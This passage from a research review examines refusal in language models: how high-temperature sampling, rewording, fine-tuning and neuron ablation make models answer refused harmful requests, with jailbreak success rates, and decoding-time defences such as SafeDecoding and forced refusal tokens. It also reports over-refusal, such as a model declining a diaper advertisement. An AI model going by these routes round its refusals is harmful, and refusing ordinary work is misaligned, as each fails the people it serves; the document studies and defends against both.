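The refusal list gave 100% partly because some answers were incoherent text containing words from the request. The human count was informal and used one author's own criteria, but it was close to the stricter judge's count. It suggests that a model with no harmful answers on a single try can give a harmful answer to about 21 of 50 requests within 100 tries. So most of the increase that Angell and colleagues found is probably real, but their percentages are best read as rates of flagged answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends reporting how many requests had two, five or ten flagged answers, which would help, though a judge can repeat the same mistake on similar answers.

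### Raising the temperature

Raising the temperature can make a rare opening far more common. In a model with only two possible tokens, going from temperature 1 to temperature 2 replaces the odds between them with their square root, so the probability of a compliant opening would rise from 0.0001 to about 0.01. In a real vocabulary, thousands of irrelevant tokens also gain probability, and much of the extra variety is nonsense unless truncation removes those tokens.

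Huang and colleagues showed in 2023 that changing the decoding settings alone could make aligned open models answer harmful requests, as Angell and colleagues recount. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on seven newer models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with up to 27 billion parameters. They used 2,650 prompts, about half of which a model should refuse. For each model, they took the prompts it refused under greedy decoding and sampled ten answers to each at temperatures of 1, 1.5 and 2.

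At temperature 2, an average of 91.9% of the sampled answers were still coherent refusals. The lowest figure was 84.0%, for Qwen3.8-27B on one of the three prompt sets. If the other 8.1% had been spread evenly over all prompts, 57% of prompts would have had at least one such answer in ten samples. The table gives the share of greedily refused prompts for which at least one of ten samples was a coherent non-refusal. These shares are lower than 57%, partly because the non-refusals were concentrated in certain prompts and partly because some were incoherent text, which the researchers didn't count as answers. The last column gives the shares when a safeguard checks the greedy opening first.

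| Model | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.5 | Temperature 2 | Temperature 2 with greedy check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% | 6.3% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% | 4.7% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% | 2.0% |

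Ten samples at temperature 1 were enough to produce an answer to some of the refused prompts, and doubling the temperature multiplied the share of prompts answered by 1.5 to 5. These shares don't measure how often answers were harmful, because some of the refused prompts were harmless and answering them was right. The labels came from a majority vote of three classifiers, which matched human labels on 45 of 50 answers. In all five disagreements, the classifiers labeled the answer a refusal and most people did not, so the table may slightly understate how often refused prompts were answered.

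The results also depend on truncation. Six of the models ran with their usual top-p and top-k limits. Llama-3.1-8B's default settings produced degenerate text in almost every answer at temperature 2, so Howard and colleagues used a different truncation rule for that model. Without truncation, the models might have refused less often, but they would probably have written far less usable text.

The safeguard, refusal-gated decoding, detects refusals by their uniform openings. The software first generates an answer greedily and compares it, token by token, with a list of known refusal openings. If the text stops matching the list, the software discards it and samples a new answer from the original prompt at the high temperature. If the text keeps matching, the software finishes the greedy refusal and returns it. This raised the share of preserved refusals at temperature 2 from 91.9% to 98.3%,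 and added 2 to 4% to the typical response time for prompts that the model answers. Unlike methods that reweight tokens towards refusal, it leaves the distribution unchanged for every prompt whose greedy answer doesn't match a refusal opening.

Asking again doesn't get around the check once it catches a prompt, because the greedy answer is nearly the same each time. Llama-3.1-8B refused nearly all of the StrongREJECT requests under greedy decoding, so a reliable check could in principle remove most of the rare harmful answers that Angell and colleagues found. Howard and colleagues drew only ten samples per prompt and didn't test this. Their check missed 2.5% to 20.3% of greedy refusals, depending on the model, mostly because the refusals opened with wording that wasn't on its list. It offers no protection when a reworded request or a jailbreak gets a compliant greedy answer, and anyone who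 runs an open model can leave it out.

Sampling results for Qwen2.5-7B also bear on shallow alignment. In one set of harmful prompts, 87 of the model's 91 greedy refusals began "I'm sorry, but I". At temperature 2, 43% of the samples left the greedy opening within four tokens, and about half of those no longer matched any known refusal opening. Yet about 93% of the model's refusals on that set remained refusals. Many samples must therefore have left the stock phrases and still refused, so refusal doesn't depend on one fixed string of tokens. The result is weaker evidence that a model can recover after it has begun to comply. Only 4.3% of the greedy refusals missed by the check for known openings began as if complying and declined later, so most refusals with unusual wording probably still start at the beginning of the answer.

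### Whether harm can be ruled out

Without truncation, softmax gives every harmful text some probability, so enough samples will produce one however the model was trained. The number needed can be very large. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer is 5 × 10⁻¹² per sample, so a 50% chance of getting one would take about 140 billion samples.

*Mission Impossible* (2024) makes a stronger claim, that an attacker who can reword a request will probably find a jailbreak. The argument has two main assumptions. One is that training on ordinary text, some of it harmful, leaves harmful answers with some probability. The other is that rewording can move the model's output distribution by up to a fixed distance ε:

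max over rewordings x′ of d( p(· | x), p(· | x′) ) = ε

where x is the original request and d measures the distance between two distributions. Some output distributions count as harmful, and together they form a harmful zone. A rewording succeeds if it moves the model into that zone, which is possible when the model starts within ε of it. The paper argues that there are so many possible harmful responses, compared with safe ones, that the zone and its surroundings cover almost every starting point.

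The second assumption has some support, because ordinary rewording can change a model's output distribution substantially on some requests. One rewrite raised Llama-3.1-8B's risk from almost nothing to 0.28, so it must have moved the output distribution by at least 0.28 in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

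The conclusion is less certain for any particular model. The theorem gives a probability over a distribution of possible models, not over attempts on one released model. It also makes an exception for models concentrated in an extremely safe area, which is where safety training is meant to put them. A large number of possible harmful texts doesn't imply a large probability, since a model can spread a total probability of one in a trillion over any number of texts. How close a given model is to the harmful zone has to be measured.

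*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) offers a different kind of proof. It assumes that the model and its target functions are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, and shows that the model cannot exactly match one function on a region of harmful inputs and a different function on a region of harmless inputs. Two real-analytic functions that agree on any open region must agree everywhere in the connected space around it. A model that matched both targets would therefore equal each of them throughout that space, so the targets could not differ.

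This step of the proof rules out exactly perfect behaviour on both kinds of input, but it gives no minimum size for the error. For example, the logistic function σ(20x) is real-analytic, so it can't be exactly 0 for all x below −1 and exactly 1 for all x above 1, but it comes within 0.00000001 of those values.

Measuring rare harm doesn't require a perfect judge. Rao, Choudhury and Aditya (2024) argue in *Jailbreak Paradox*, a work in progress, that no perfect jailbreak classifier can exist without a fixed definition of alignment, and that a weaker model can't consistently detect whether a stronger one has been jailbroken. But a judge that catches nearly all harmful answers and wrongly flags one harmless answer in ten million would be accurate enough to measure a query risk of one in ten thousand.

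## What base models already know about refusing

How much safety training has to teach depends on what a base model has already learned from ordinary text. Qi and colleagues tested one part of this on the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. They fixed a few words of refusal at the start of each answer to the 330 HEx-PHI requests, let the model continue, and measured the share of harmful answers:

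| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Without a supplied opening, the aligned version of Gemma-7B gave harmful answers to 2.1% of the same requests. A five-word opening therefore brought both base models to about the same rate of harmful answers as a safety-trained model.

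This result fits both latent safety and shallow alignment, because the base models wrote most of the refusal themselves before any safety training, which leaves little for that training to change. For example, if a base model opens with a refusal to 5% of harmful requests and continues to refuse in 98% of those cases, training that raises only the first figure to 99% produces a model that refuses 97% of harmful requests. Qi and colleagues call this a shortcut and argue that current safety training works this way.

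"I apologize, but I cannot" is already a refusal, and a base model given that opening only has to finish the sentence consistently. The result therefore doesn't show that the model recognises harm. "I apologize" alone could still lead into an answer, which may be why about 14% of the answers that began with it were harmful.

Qi and colleagues' test can't separate the effect of the opening from the effect of the request, because HEx-PHI contains only harmful requests. A control would supply the same opening after harmless requests, such as one for a cake recipe. If a base model refused these just as often, the opening alone would explain the result. If it answered them more often, the request would matter too.

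### The same kind of opening on harmless requests

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, October 2026) mainly studies how opening words trigger mathematical reasoning, but it also tests refusal in the base model Olmo-3-7B. The test used XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones that sound similar, such as how to kill a Python process. The model wrote eight answers to each request, and the classifier WildGuard judged them.

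| Opening supplied | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | Harmful answers to unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 5.5% | 27.3% |
| "I'm sorry" | 99.4% | 89.1% | 0.1% |
| "Sure," | 17.7% | 3.6% | 56.5% |
| "Okay," after a space | 38.3% | 9.2% | 42.4% |
| "Okay," after a full stop and a blank line | 81.9% | 4.3% | 0.2% |

After "I'm sorry", Olmo refused 89.1% of safe requests. A refusal opening might therefore produce rates about as low as those in Qi and colleagues' test on almost any request. That figure for Olmo may be somewhat high, because WildGuard's input included the supplied apology, and it could have counted some muddled answers as refusals. The safe requests were also chosen to sound dangerous, and Olmo might refuse an ordinary one, such as a request for a cake recipe, less often.

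The apology barely changed the gap between unsafe and safe requests when the same figures are measured in log-odds. The log-odds of refusal were 3.1 higher for unsafe requests than for safe ones with no opening, and 3.0 higher with the apology. The apology added about 5 to the log-odds for both kinds of request, so Olmo still distinguished them, although the distinction now had little effect on what it wrote. The 3.0 is a rough figure because only about ten of the 1,600 answers to unsafe requests were not refusals.

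The first row of the table is better evidence that a base model can recognise harm. With nothing supplied, Olmo refused unsafe requests ten times as often as safe ones that used similar language.

The last two rows differ only in the spacing before "Okay". After a blank line, "Okay" raised the refusal rate for unsafe requests by about 26 points compared with no opening, without raising it for safe ones. "Okay" doesn't hint at refusal, so this is strong evidence for latent safety. In one example, the model began by thinking about the request, called it "a serious and illegal question" and declined.

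It is unclear where Olmo learned this. "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in its mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on selected text. Some of the traces came from models such as QwQ and Gemini, which had already had safety training, so Olmo may have picked up part of its caution from them. Its internal activations moved closer to those for the traces after the blank-line "Okay", but also after the other "Okay", which made it less cautious. The effect didn't carry over to two Qwen3 base models, which refused fewer unsafe requests after the blank-line "Okay". The apology and "Sure" worked much as they did on Olmo.

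### Refusing without a supplied opening

Other base models besides Olmo also refuse by themselves. In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, using greedy decoding. On average, 48% of the answers opened with a common refusal phrase, compared with 90% for the chat versions of the same models. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the Llama-3-8B base model refused 48% of another set of harmful requests, while Qwen-2.5-7B refused 35% and Mistral-7B refused 16%.

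These rates depend heavily on the prompt. A follow-up test in the comments on *Base LLMs Refuse Too* found that Pythia 12B, an older base model, refused 13% of harmful requests in a plain user-and-assistant format. When the prompt began by describing a helpful and polite AI assistant, Pythia refused all of them. Many of these were what Kissane and colleagues call incompetent refusals, made on the grounds that the model doesn't understand the request or can't carry it out. A check for refusal phrases counts these responses even though they show no recognition of harm.

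One commenter notes that a base model would probably predict fewer scruples from a "henchman" than from an "assistant". In these tests the model continues a conversation with an assistant, so the refusal rate measures how often it predicts that such a character will refuse. The same weights could produce a very different rate if the conversation were framed differently.

Some researchers looked for the source of these refusals inside the model. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) write that base models do not refuse harmful requests, but refusal rates measured later contradict this. They also found that a single direction in a chat model's activations that controls its refusals already separates harmful from harmless prompts in the base model. Kissane and colleagues removed this direction from the Qwen and Gemma base models,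 and the refusals almost disappeared.

Yu and colleagues searched three base models for a small set of neurons that could produce refusals on its own. In each model, they found such a set with less than 1% of the neurons. When they removed these sets, the models refused almost nothing, and the attack success rate on HarmBench rose from between 33% and 48% to about 90%. Removing random sets of the same size had much less effect.

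This shows that the base models' refusals have an identifiable cause, but it is weaker evidence that the models recognise harm. The search looked for a set of neurons that would produce refusals on its own and whose removal would leave the model producing harmful answers. It did not reward answering harmless requests, so a set that refused everything would have qualified. Independent searches on one Llama-3-8B checkpoint also found sets that overlapped by only 26% on average, so there is no single "refusal circuit".

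Another way to test recognition is to teach a model refusals without showing it what to refuse. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) trained base models on responses, including some refusals, without the instructions they answered. The trained models refused unsafe requests, although this training had never paired a refusal with a request. Much of the link between unsafe requests and refusals must therefore have come from pretraining. However, the refusals explained which safety policy the missing request had broken, so the models could have learned from them which topics to avoid.

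### Chatbot text in pretraining data

Web text has included chatbot refusals since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so a base model trained on that text could have copied them. Commenters on *Base LLMs Refuse Too* raised further doubts about the newer models. Qwen2's pretraining data included instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models, and the commenters suspected that Qwen 1.5's data was similar. Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data.

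LLaMA 1's web data predates ChatGPT, but it still refused about half of the harmful requests, so a base model doesn't need chatbot text to learn to refuse. Its refusals were short and blunt, unlike those of its chat version, and removing the refusal direction didn't stop them. The Qwen and Gemma base models often refused in the style of a chatbot. Chatbot text in their training data is a plausible reason for the difference, though LLaMA 1 was also weaker and sometimes just repeated the instruction.

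A cleaner test would be to remove the refusals from a model's training data and train it again. Wang, Dravid and colleagues made a similar edit to study reasoning. They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a sample of Olmo's mid-training data, which raised the model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 2.4% to 37.2% when its answer had to open with "Chicken". An opening can therefore get its effect from the text that followed it in training. They didn't try this with refusals, but they found documents in both the pretraining and mid-training data with paragraphs that began "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "As an AI".

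Some developers now deliberately add refusals to pretraining data. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes turning the most harmful web pages in a collection into dialogues in which an assistant declines a request and explains why. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) adds passages of reflection on safety to the pretraining text. With these passages, the attack success rate on a base model, before any fine-tuning, fell from 9.9% to 2.9%, and to 1.0% in a second version. Over-refusal can also start during pretraining. The same paper reports that SafeLM, an earlier model with safety-focused pretraining, declined to help with an advertisement for diapers.

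For models like these, "base" no longer means "before safety training", so the KL divergence between such a base model and its aligned version measures only what the last stage of training changed. If the base model had already learned to refuse, the comparison would understate the effect of safety training on both the first token and later ones.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Before the work on shallow safety, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) described the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with users. To test this, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 examples. Human judges rated its answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases.

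There was much less evidence about safety. Only 13 of the 1,000 examples involved toxic or malicious requests. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. Zhou and colleagues found that it was more likely to respond unsafely when that intent was implicit.

Superficial alignment and shallow safety alignment are different claims. Superficial alignment is about how much training adds to what a model knows, while shallow safety alignment is about where in an answer training changes the probabilities. Alignment could be superficial without being shallow if training brought out an existing tendency to refuse at every position in the answer.

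Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tested the hypothesis with token probabilities. They had Llama-2-7B-Chat answer 1,000 requests using greedy decoding. At each position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and recorded where it ranked the chat model's chosen token. The base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. The lower-ranked tokens were often stylistic, such as "Here" and "However", or typical of refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot". After about five tokens, the chosen token's average rank was better than fifth.

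Despite the high agreement on tokens, the base model could have given different answers on its own, because at every step it was reading the chat model's text, including its opening. In an answer of 100 tokens, about eight would also fall outside the base model's top three, and one of those can be the "cannot" that makes the answer a refusal. Since 800 of the 1,000 requests were ordinary, the averages mainly describe helpful answers.

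Lin and colleagues then tried using no training at all, instead placing a description of a careful assistant and a few sample answers before each request. On 200 harmful requests, this raised the average safety score of the Llama-2-70B base model from 1.50 to 4.96 out of 5. With a single sample answer, about renewable energy, the score was still 4.88. The description did mention harmlessness and refusing controversial topics, but the model had to identify which requests that applied to. This is better evidence of latent safety than a supplied apology, because the prompt was the same for every request. The score of 1.50 without the prompt also shows that little of this capacity appears by default.

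Critics of the hypothesis point to skills that a change of style doesn't bring out. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) trained Llama-3 8B on either the 1,000 LIMA examples or 1,000 examples of a single task. Training on the task worked far better for both mathematics and multi-step reasoning questions.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the disagreement comes from vague terms such as "knowledge". They define the complexity of a task T for a model with weights θ as the length of the shortest program P that uses the model to reach a score of δ:

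C(T, δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P on T, given θ, ≥ δ }

According to the hypothesis, many hard tasks have short programs once a pretrained model is available. A program can be a prompt, a set of training examples or a change to the weights. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that pretrained models could perform well at mathematics, translation and instruction following, but sometimes needed programs of megabytes or gigabytes to reach their best results. After further training, much shorter programs gave the same performance. The training made existing abilities far easier to reach, a substantial change even if it adds little knowledge.

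They didn't test safety, but their definition helps explain the refusal openings. "I apologize, but I cannot" is a very short program that nearly solves the task of avoiding harmful answers, but a refusal opening is a poor program if the task also includes answering harmless requests. For Olmo, a short program for selective refusal does exist, and it is "Okay" after a blank line rather than an apology. The average of the share of unsafe requests that Olmo refused and the share of safe ones that it didn't refuse is 75% with no opening, 55% with "I'm sorry" and 89% with "Okay" after a blank line.

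### What a linear layer can recover

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial. A language model's last step multiplies its final hidden state h by a matrix W to get the logits. Chen and colleagues froze the rest of a base model and trained only an addition to that matrix:

logits = (W + ΔW) h

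They chose ΔW to minimise the KL divergence from the aligned model's next-token probabilities. The addition can change which token the model picks, but not how the earlier layers process the text, and Chen and colleagues call whatever it captures superficial knowledge. They then compared three versions of Llama 2 at two sizes:

| Test | Base | Base with new layer | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers (AdvBench), 7B | 66% | 0% | 0% |
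| Harmful answers (AdvBench), 13B | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| School mathematics, 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| School mathematics, 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| Truthful and informative answers, 7B | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| Truthful and informative answers, 13B | 23% | 55% | 71% |

Across both model sizes combined, the layer recovered all of the safety gain, 78% of the gain in truthfulness and 58% of the gain in mathematics. Safety was also the easiest to recover in other models. In Mistral-7B, the layer cut harmful answers from 92% to 12%, compared with 6% for the aligned version, but recovered only about a quarter of the gain in mathematics.

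The base and aligned models differed most over roughly the first ten tokens, and there the new layer brought the divergence close to zero. Later in the answer the models differed less, but the layer couldn't remove as much of the difference. In one mathematics problem, the layer gave the base model the aligned model's orderly style, but the model still got the final sum wrong.

A linear layer can make a model refuse selectively only if the base model's hidden state already separates the requests to refuse from the others. If the layer was selective, the safety result would therefore be strong evidence that the base model already recognizes which requests to refuse. AdvBench can't show that the layer was selective, because all its requests are harmful and a layer that refused anything sensitive would also score 0%. The test was also easy because Chen and colleagues trained the layer on 421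 AdvBench requests and tested it on 100 others from the same set. The "superficial" change is also large, since ΔW contains about 131 million numbers for Llama-2-7B.

In a second version of the experiment, the linear layer took only the base model's highest logits as input, instead of the hidden state, and predicted how the aligned model's logits would differ from them. Harmful answers from Llama-2-7B again fell from 66% to 0%. Without further training, the same layer cut the 13B base model's harmful answers from 80% to 0%. The base models' next-token scores therefore contained enough information to produce refusals throughout this test, although the models usually answered without the layer.

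Chen and colleagues also trained the base models on the LIMA data. The share of harmful answers rose from 66% to 84% for Llama-2-7B but fell from 92% to 68% for Mistral. A small amount of training can evidently bring out either compliance or refusal, depending on the examples and the model.

Chen and colleagues also tested the linear layer on a model whose safety training had been undone. After they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on data known to have this effect, it gave harmful answers to 96% of the requests. Adding the layer that reads logits reduced this to 8%, while the prompt from Lin and colleagues, which had worked on the base model, reduced it only to 93%. The fine-tuned model's logits therefore still contained enough information for a linear correction to restore most refusals.

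## Raising the probability of refusal during generation

If an aligned model has a hidden tendency to refuse, a small change to how the software picks tokens should reveal it without retraining. Several defences against jailbreaks make such changes, so they also serve as tests of latent safety. An increase in refusals isn't enough to show latent safety, however, because a model can refuse without having recognised any harm. The base model Olmo refused most safe requests after being supplied with "I'm sorry".

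Selectivity is a better test. If L is the log-odds that a model refuses, the gap between harmful and harmless requests is

G = L(harmful) − L(harmless)

Adding 2 to the log-odds of refusal for both harmful and harmless requests makes the model more cautious overall but leaves the gap between the two unchanged. An intervention that widens the gap reveals a distinction that the model's ordinary answers did not show, as long as the intervention doesn't supply its own judgement of harm.

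That condition rules out some methods as evidence. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space*, adjust the logits of a whole answer so that it scores higher with a separate reward model, and any gain in safety could come from what the reward model has learned. In a comparison that is still relevant, they sampled 32 answers to each harmful request from a Llama base model with 1 billion parameters and kept the answer with the highest reward. The share of harmful answers fell from 66.0% to 43.7%, but doubling the number of samples to 64 didn't lower it further. For many requests, either safe answers were too rare to appear in 64 samples or the reward model didn't prefer them.

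### An expert model that refuses more often

SafeDecoding, the defence by Xu and colleagues, combines a model with a fine-tuned copy of it, which they call the expert model. To train the expert, they gave the original model 36 harmful queries from 18 categories, sampled two answers to each and kept those that GPT-4 judged to be refusals. Fine-tuning the copy on these refusals, at most 72, took under a minute. They used the model's own refusals because those from a public dataset might have changed the copy's opening words so much that the two models' lists of likely tokens no longer matched.

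At each step, the software takes the k most probable tokens from each model and keeps those on both lists, with k just large enough to leave at least c candidates. Each candidate v then gets the score

P(v) = p(v) + α × ( p_expert(v) − p(v) )

where p is the original model's probability. The software rescales the scores to sum to one. With α at 0 the result is the original model's distribution over the candidates, and with α at 1 it is the expert's. A larger α goes past the expert in the same direction. Xu and colleagues set c to 5 and α to 3. They applied the formula to the first two tokens only and used greedy decoding for the rest, because steering the whole answer would be slower and could make it too cautious.

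Suppose the expert for the invented four-token model still gives "Sure" the highest probability. With c set to 3, the two models' top three tokens have only "Sure" and "I" in common, so k rises to 4 and all four tokens become candidates.

| First token | Original | Expert | Score with α = 3 | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.79 | 0.50 | −0.08 | 0 |
| I | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
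| Here | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Sorry | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.37 |

The example treats the negative score as zero. Both models would open with "Sure" under greedy decoding, but the combination opens with "I" or "Sorry" every time. The expert only has to shift probability toward refusal, because the formula triples the difference between the two models.

The formula also triples the expert's mistakes. Suppose that for a harmless request the original model gives "Here" a probability of 0.70 and "I" 0.10, and the slightly overcautious expert gives them 0.50 and 0.30. The scores are then 0.10 for "Here" and 0.70 for "I".

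In 2024, SafeDecoding reduced the highest success rate among the six jailbreaks to 4% on Llama 2, 9% on Vicuna, 12% on Falcon and 18% on Guanaco. It did much worse on the uncensored Dolphin, where success rates stayed between 24% and 100%. Dolphin refused so rarely that Xu and colleagues had to instruct it to reject requests before they could collect refusals for its expert. This fits the idea that the method amplifies an existing tendency to refuse and helps less where that tendency is weak.

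These success rates come from checking answers against a list of refusal phrases, so an answer that refuses and then complies counts as safe. Xu and colleagues report such a reversal in 31 of 250 responses. However, GPT-4's harm ratings, which don't depend on those phrases, also fell for Vicuna's answers, to between 1.08 and 1.44 on a scale from 1 to 5.

The defence seemed to reduce the quality of ordinary answers only slightly. On MT-Bench, a set of questions on subjects such as writing, mathematics and coding, Vicuna's score fell from 6.70 to 6.63 and Llama 2's from 6.38 to 6.07. Vicuna's expert scored only 3.46 on its own because it often refused harmless requests. Its training examples were all refusals, so they did not teach it when to answer. Xu and colleagues left attackers who adapt to the defence for future work, and suggested randomly varying α and the number of steered tokens.

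### SafeDecoding on a newer Llama

MT-Bench is an easy test of selectivity because its questions are far from any harmful subject. In 2026, Howard and colleagues ran a harder test on Llama-3.1-8B, using harmless prompts that touch on sensitive subjects. The table compares ordinary sampling at temperature 2 with SafeDecoding followed by the same sampling.

| Prompt set | Harmful refused, ordinary | Harmful refused, SafeDecoding | Harmless answered, ordinary | Harmless answered, SafeDecoding |
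|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 86.3% | 99.7% | 88.1% | 33.9% |
| XSTest | 91.3% | 98.1% | 88.5% | 56.2% |
| WildJailbreak | 71.9% | 93.4% | 93.0% | 70.9% |

With SafeDecoding, Llama refused nearly every harmful JailbreakBench prompt but answered only about a third of the harmless ones. If every unanswered harmless prompt counts as a refusal, the gap G fell from 4.4 to 4.2 on XSTest and stayed at 3.5 on WildJailbreak. It rose from 3.8 to 5.1 on JailbreakBench, but that estimate depends on about three non-refusals in 1,000 samples. SafeDecoding thus mostly made Llama more likely to refuse harmful and harmless prompts alike, much as the apology did with Olmo. Llama refused harmful prompts more often than harmless ones both with and without SafeDecoding.

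The setup may have exaggerated the effect. Howard and colleagues used the official expert, which Xu and colleagues' project had made for Llama 3 rather than Llama 3.1. An expert made for Llama 3.1 might have refused fewer harmless prompts. Howard and colleagues' software could also read only the top 20 tokens from each model, and in a pilot run the shared list was too short at 21% of the steered steps.

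*Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* reports that Gemma 2 often gave empty answers when used with SafeDecoding. On Qwen2.5, SafeDecoding lowered the average success rate of eight jailbreaks only from 50.8% to 29.3%.

### One forced opening token

The same paper proposes a simpler defence, D-STT, which needs no expert. It collects 72 of the model's own refusals and counts how they begin:

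P_safety(v) = (number of refusals that begin with v) / 72

The software draws the first token of every answer from this distribution, and the model generates the rest. For Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, the first token is always "I". For Llama 2 and Vicuna, it is "I" nearly 90% of the time and "As" or "It" otherwise. Refusals from GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 also all began with "I".

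D-STT is a cleaner test of latent safety than SafeDecoding because it forces the same token, "I", for every request. The model can continue with "I cannot" or "I'm glad you asked", so any selectivity in which requests are refused must come from the model. The table gives results without and with the forced token. The first column shows the average success rate of eight jailbreaks, and the last shows the share of problems solved in a standard coding test.

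| Model | Jailbreaks that succeed | Safe XSTest requests refused | Coding problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 11.0% → 1.0% | 41.2% → 42.4% | 14.0% → 12.2% |
| Vicuna | 78.5% → 8.0% | 34.0% → 36.0% | 16.5% → 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | 50.8% → 15.0% | 2.0% → 4.0% | 72.0% → 63.4% |

If every failed jailbreak counts as a refusal, the gap widened by about 1.1 for Qwen2.5, 2.5 for Llama 2 and 3.6 for Vicuna. This is much better evidence for latent safety than the SafeDecoding comparison. Most of these jailbreaks changed the probability of the opening far more than they changed what the model would write after "I".

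The comparison doesn't separate harmfulness from format, because only the harmful requests came in jailbreak formats. A model that continued "I" with a refusal whenever a request was oddly worded would also seem selective. Testing harmless requests in the same formats would show whether the model was responding to harm or to wording.

Forcing answers to begin with a different word helps to show how much "I" itself contributes. PAIR, an attack in which another model rewrites the request, succeeded against Vicuna 88% of the time without a defence, 46% when every answer had to begin with "Hi" and 6% with D-STT. Preventing a compliant opening therefore stopped about half of the successful attacks on Vicuna, but it stopped none on Llama 2, where the success rate stayed at 18% with "Hi" and fell to 0% with D-STT. The paper concludes that the token activates a safety mechanism learned in training.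 A simpler explanation is that "I" often precedes a refusal in the training data and "Hi" seldom does. Under either explanation, the model has to treat harmful and harmless requests differently after the same word.

A longer forced opening, such as "I cannot", removes that choice. On Llama 2, usefulness ratings fell by 1.5% with one forced token, 11.1% with two and 23.5% with four. Safety ratings were only about 3% better with four tokens than with one.

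Even a single-token intervention can make a model less useful. Gemma 2 refused 20.8% of safe XSTest requests, up from 12.0%, and its coding score fell from 58.5% to 51.8%. The coding evaluation already strips out the introductory sentence beginning with "I", and the paper calls the remaining losses "extremely marginal", although Qwen2.5 lost 8.5 points. Accuracy on mathematics problems was unchanged for three models and fell by 1.5 points for Vicuna.

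*Decoding One Safety Trigger Token* also tested attackers who know the defence. One attack told the model to avoid common refusal words, and it failed on both Llama 2 and Vicuna. A stronger attack used Llama 2's gradients to make a helpful phrase follow the forced "I". It failed on all 20 requests, and the same attack texts also failed on three other models. In one example, Llama 2 opened with the helpful phrase but then declined, a recovery that a strict version of shallow alignment would not predict. However, the stronger attack was tested on only 20 requests and was built only for Llama 2.

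Some existing attacks still worked, including ReNeLLM, which places requests inside tasks such as completing code. It succeeded 46% of the time on Vicuna, 40% on Gemma 2 and 38% on Qwen2.5. For this kind of request, forcing a good refusal token isn't always enough to bring back a refusal. In one case, Vicuna continued the forced token as "I have enhanced the code" and then gave harmful steps.

### The probability of an unwritten disclaimer

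Another way to look for recognition of harm is to check the answer while the model is writing it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, noticed that jailbroken models sometimes add a warning after a harmful answer. Their method, SafeProbing, measures how likely such a warning is at many points in the answer. At a random 20% of token positions, the software adds the phrase "Note that this is" to a copy of the text and calculates how well "illegal and unethical" would continue it:

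ℓ(t) = −(1/n) × Σᵢ ln p(dᵢ | x, y₁ … yₜ, s, d₁ … dᵢ₋₁)

Here s is the added phrase and d₁ to dₙ are the tokens of "illegal and unethical". If ℓ falls below 2, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.14 per token, the software stops the answer and returns a fixed refusal. SafeProbing bases this decision on a probability that ordinary generation would rarely reveal, and it doesn't raise the model's own probability of refusing.

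Zhao and colleagues usually read ℓ from a copy of the model they had trained on about 900 labelled examples to separate harmful from harmless text. The check without this additional training is more informative about latent safety. On Qwen2.5-7B, under three jailbreaks, it raised the share of requests that ended safely from about 18% to 90.3%, and it stopped answers to 23 of 250 safe XSTest requests. Training raised the safe share to 93.1% and reduced the false alarms to 18. On Mistral-7B, the check without the additional training raised the safe share from about 11% to 87.4%, with 17 false alarms.

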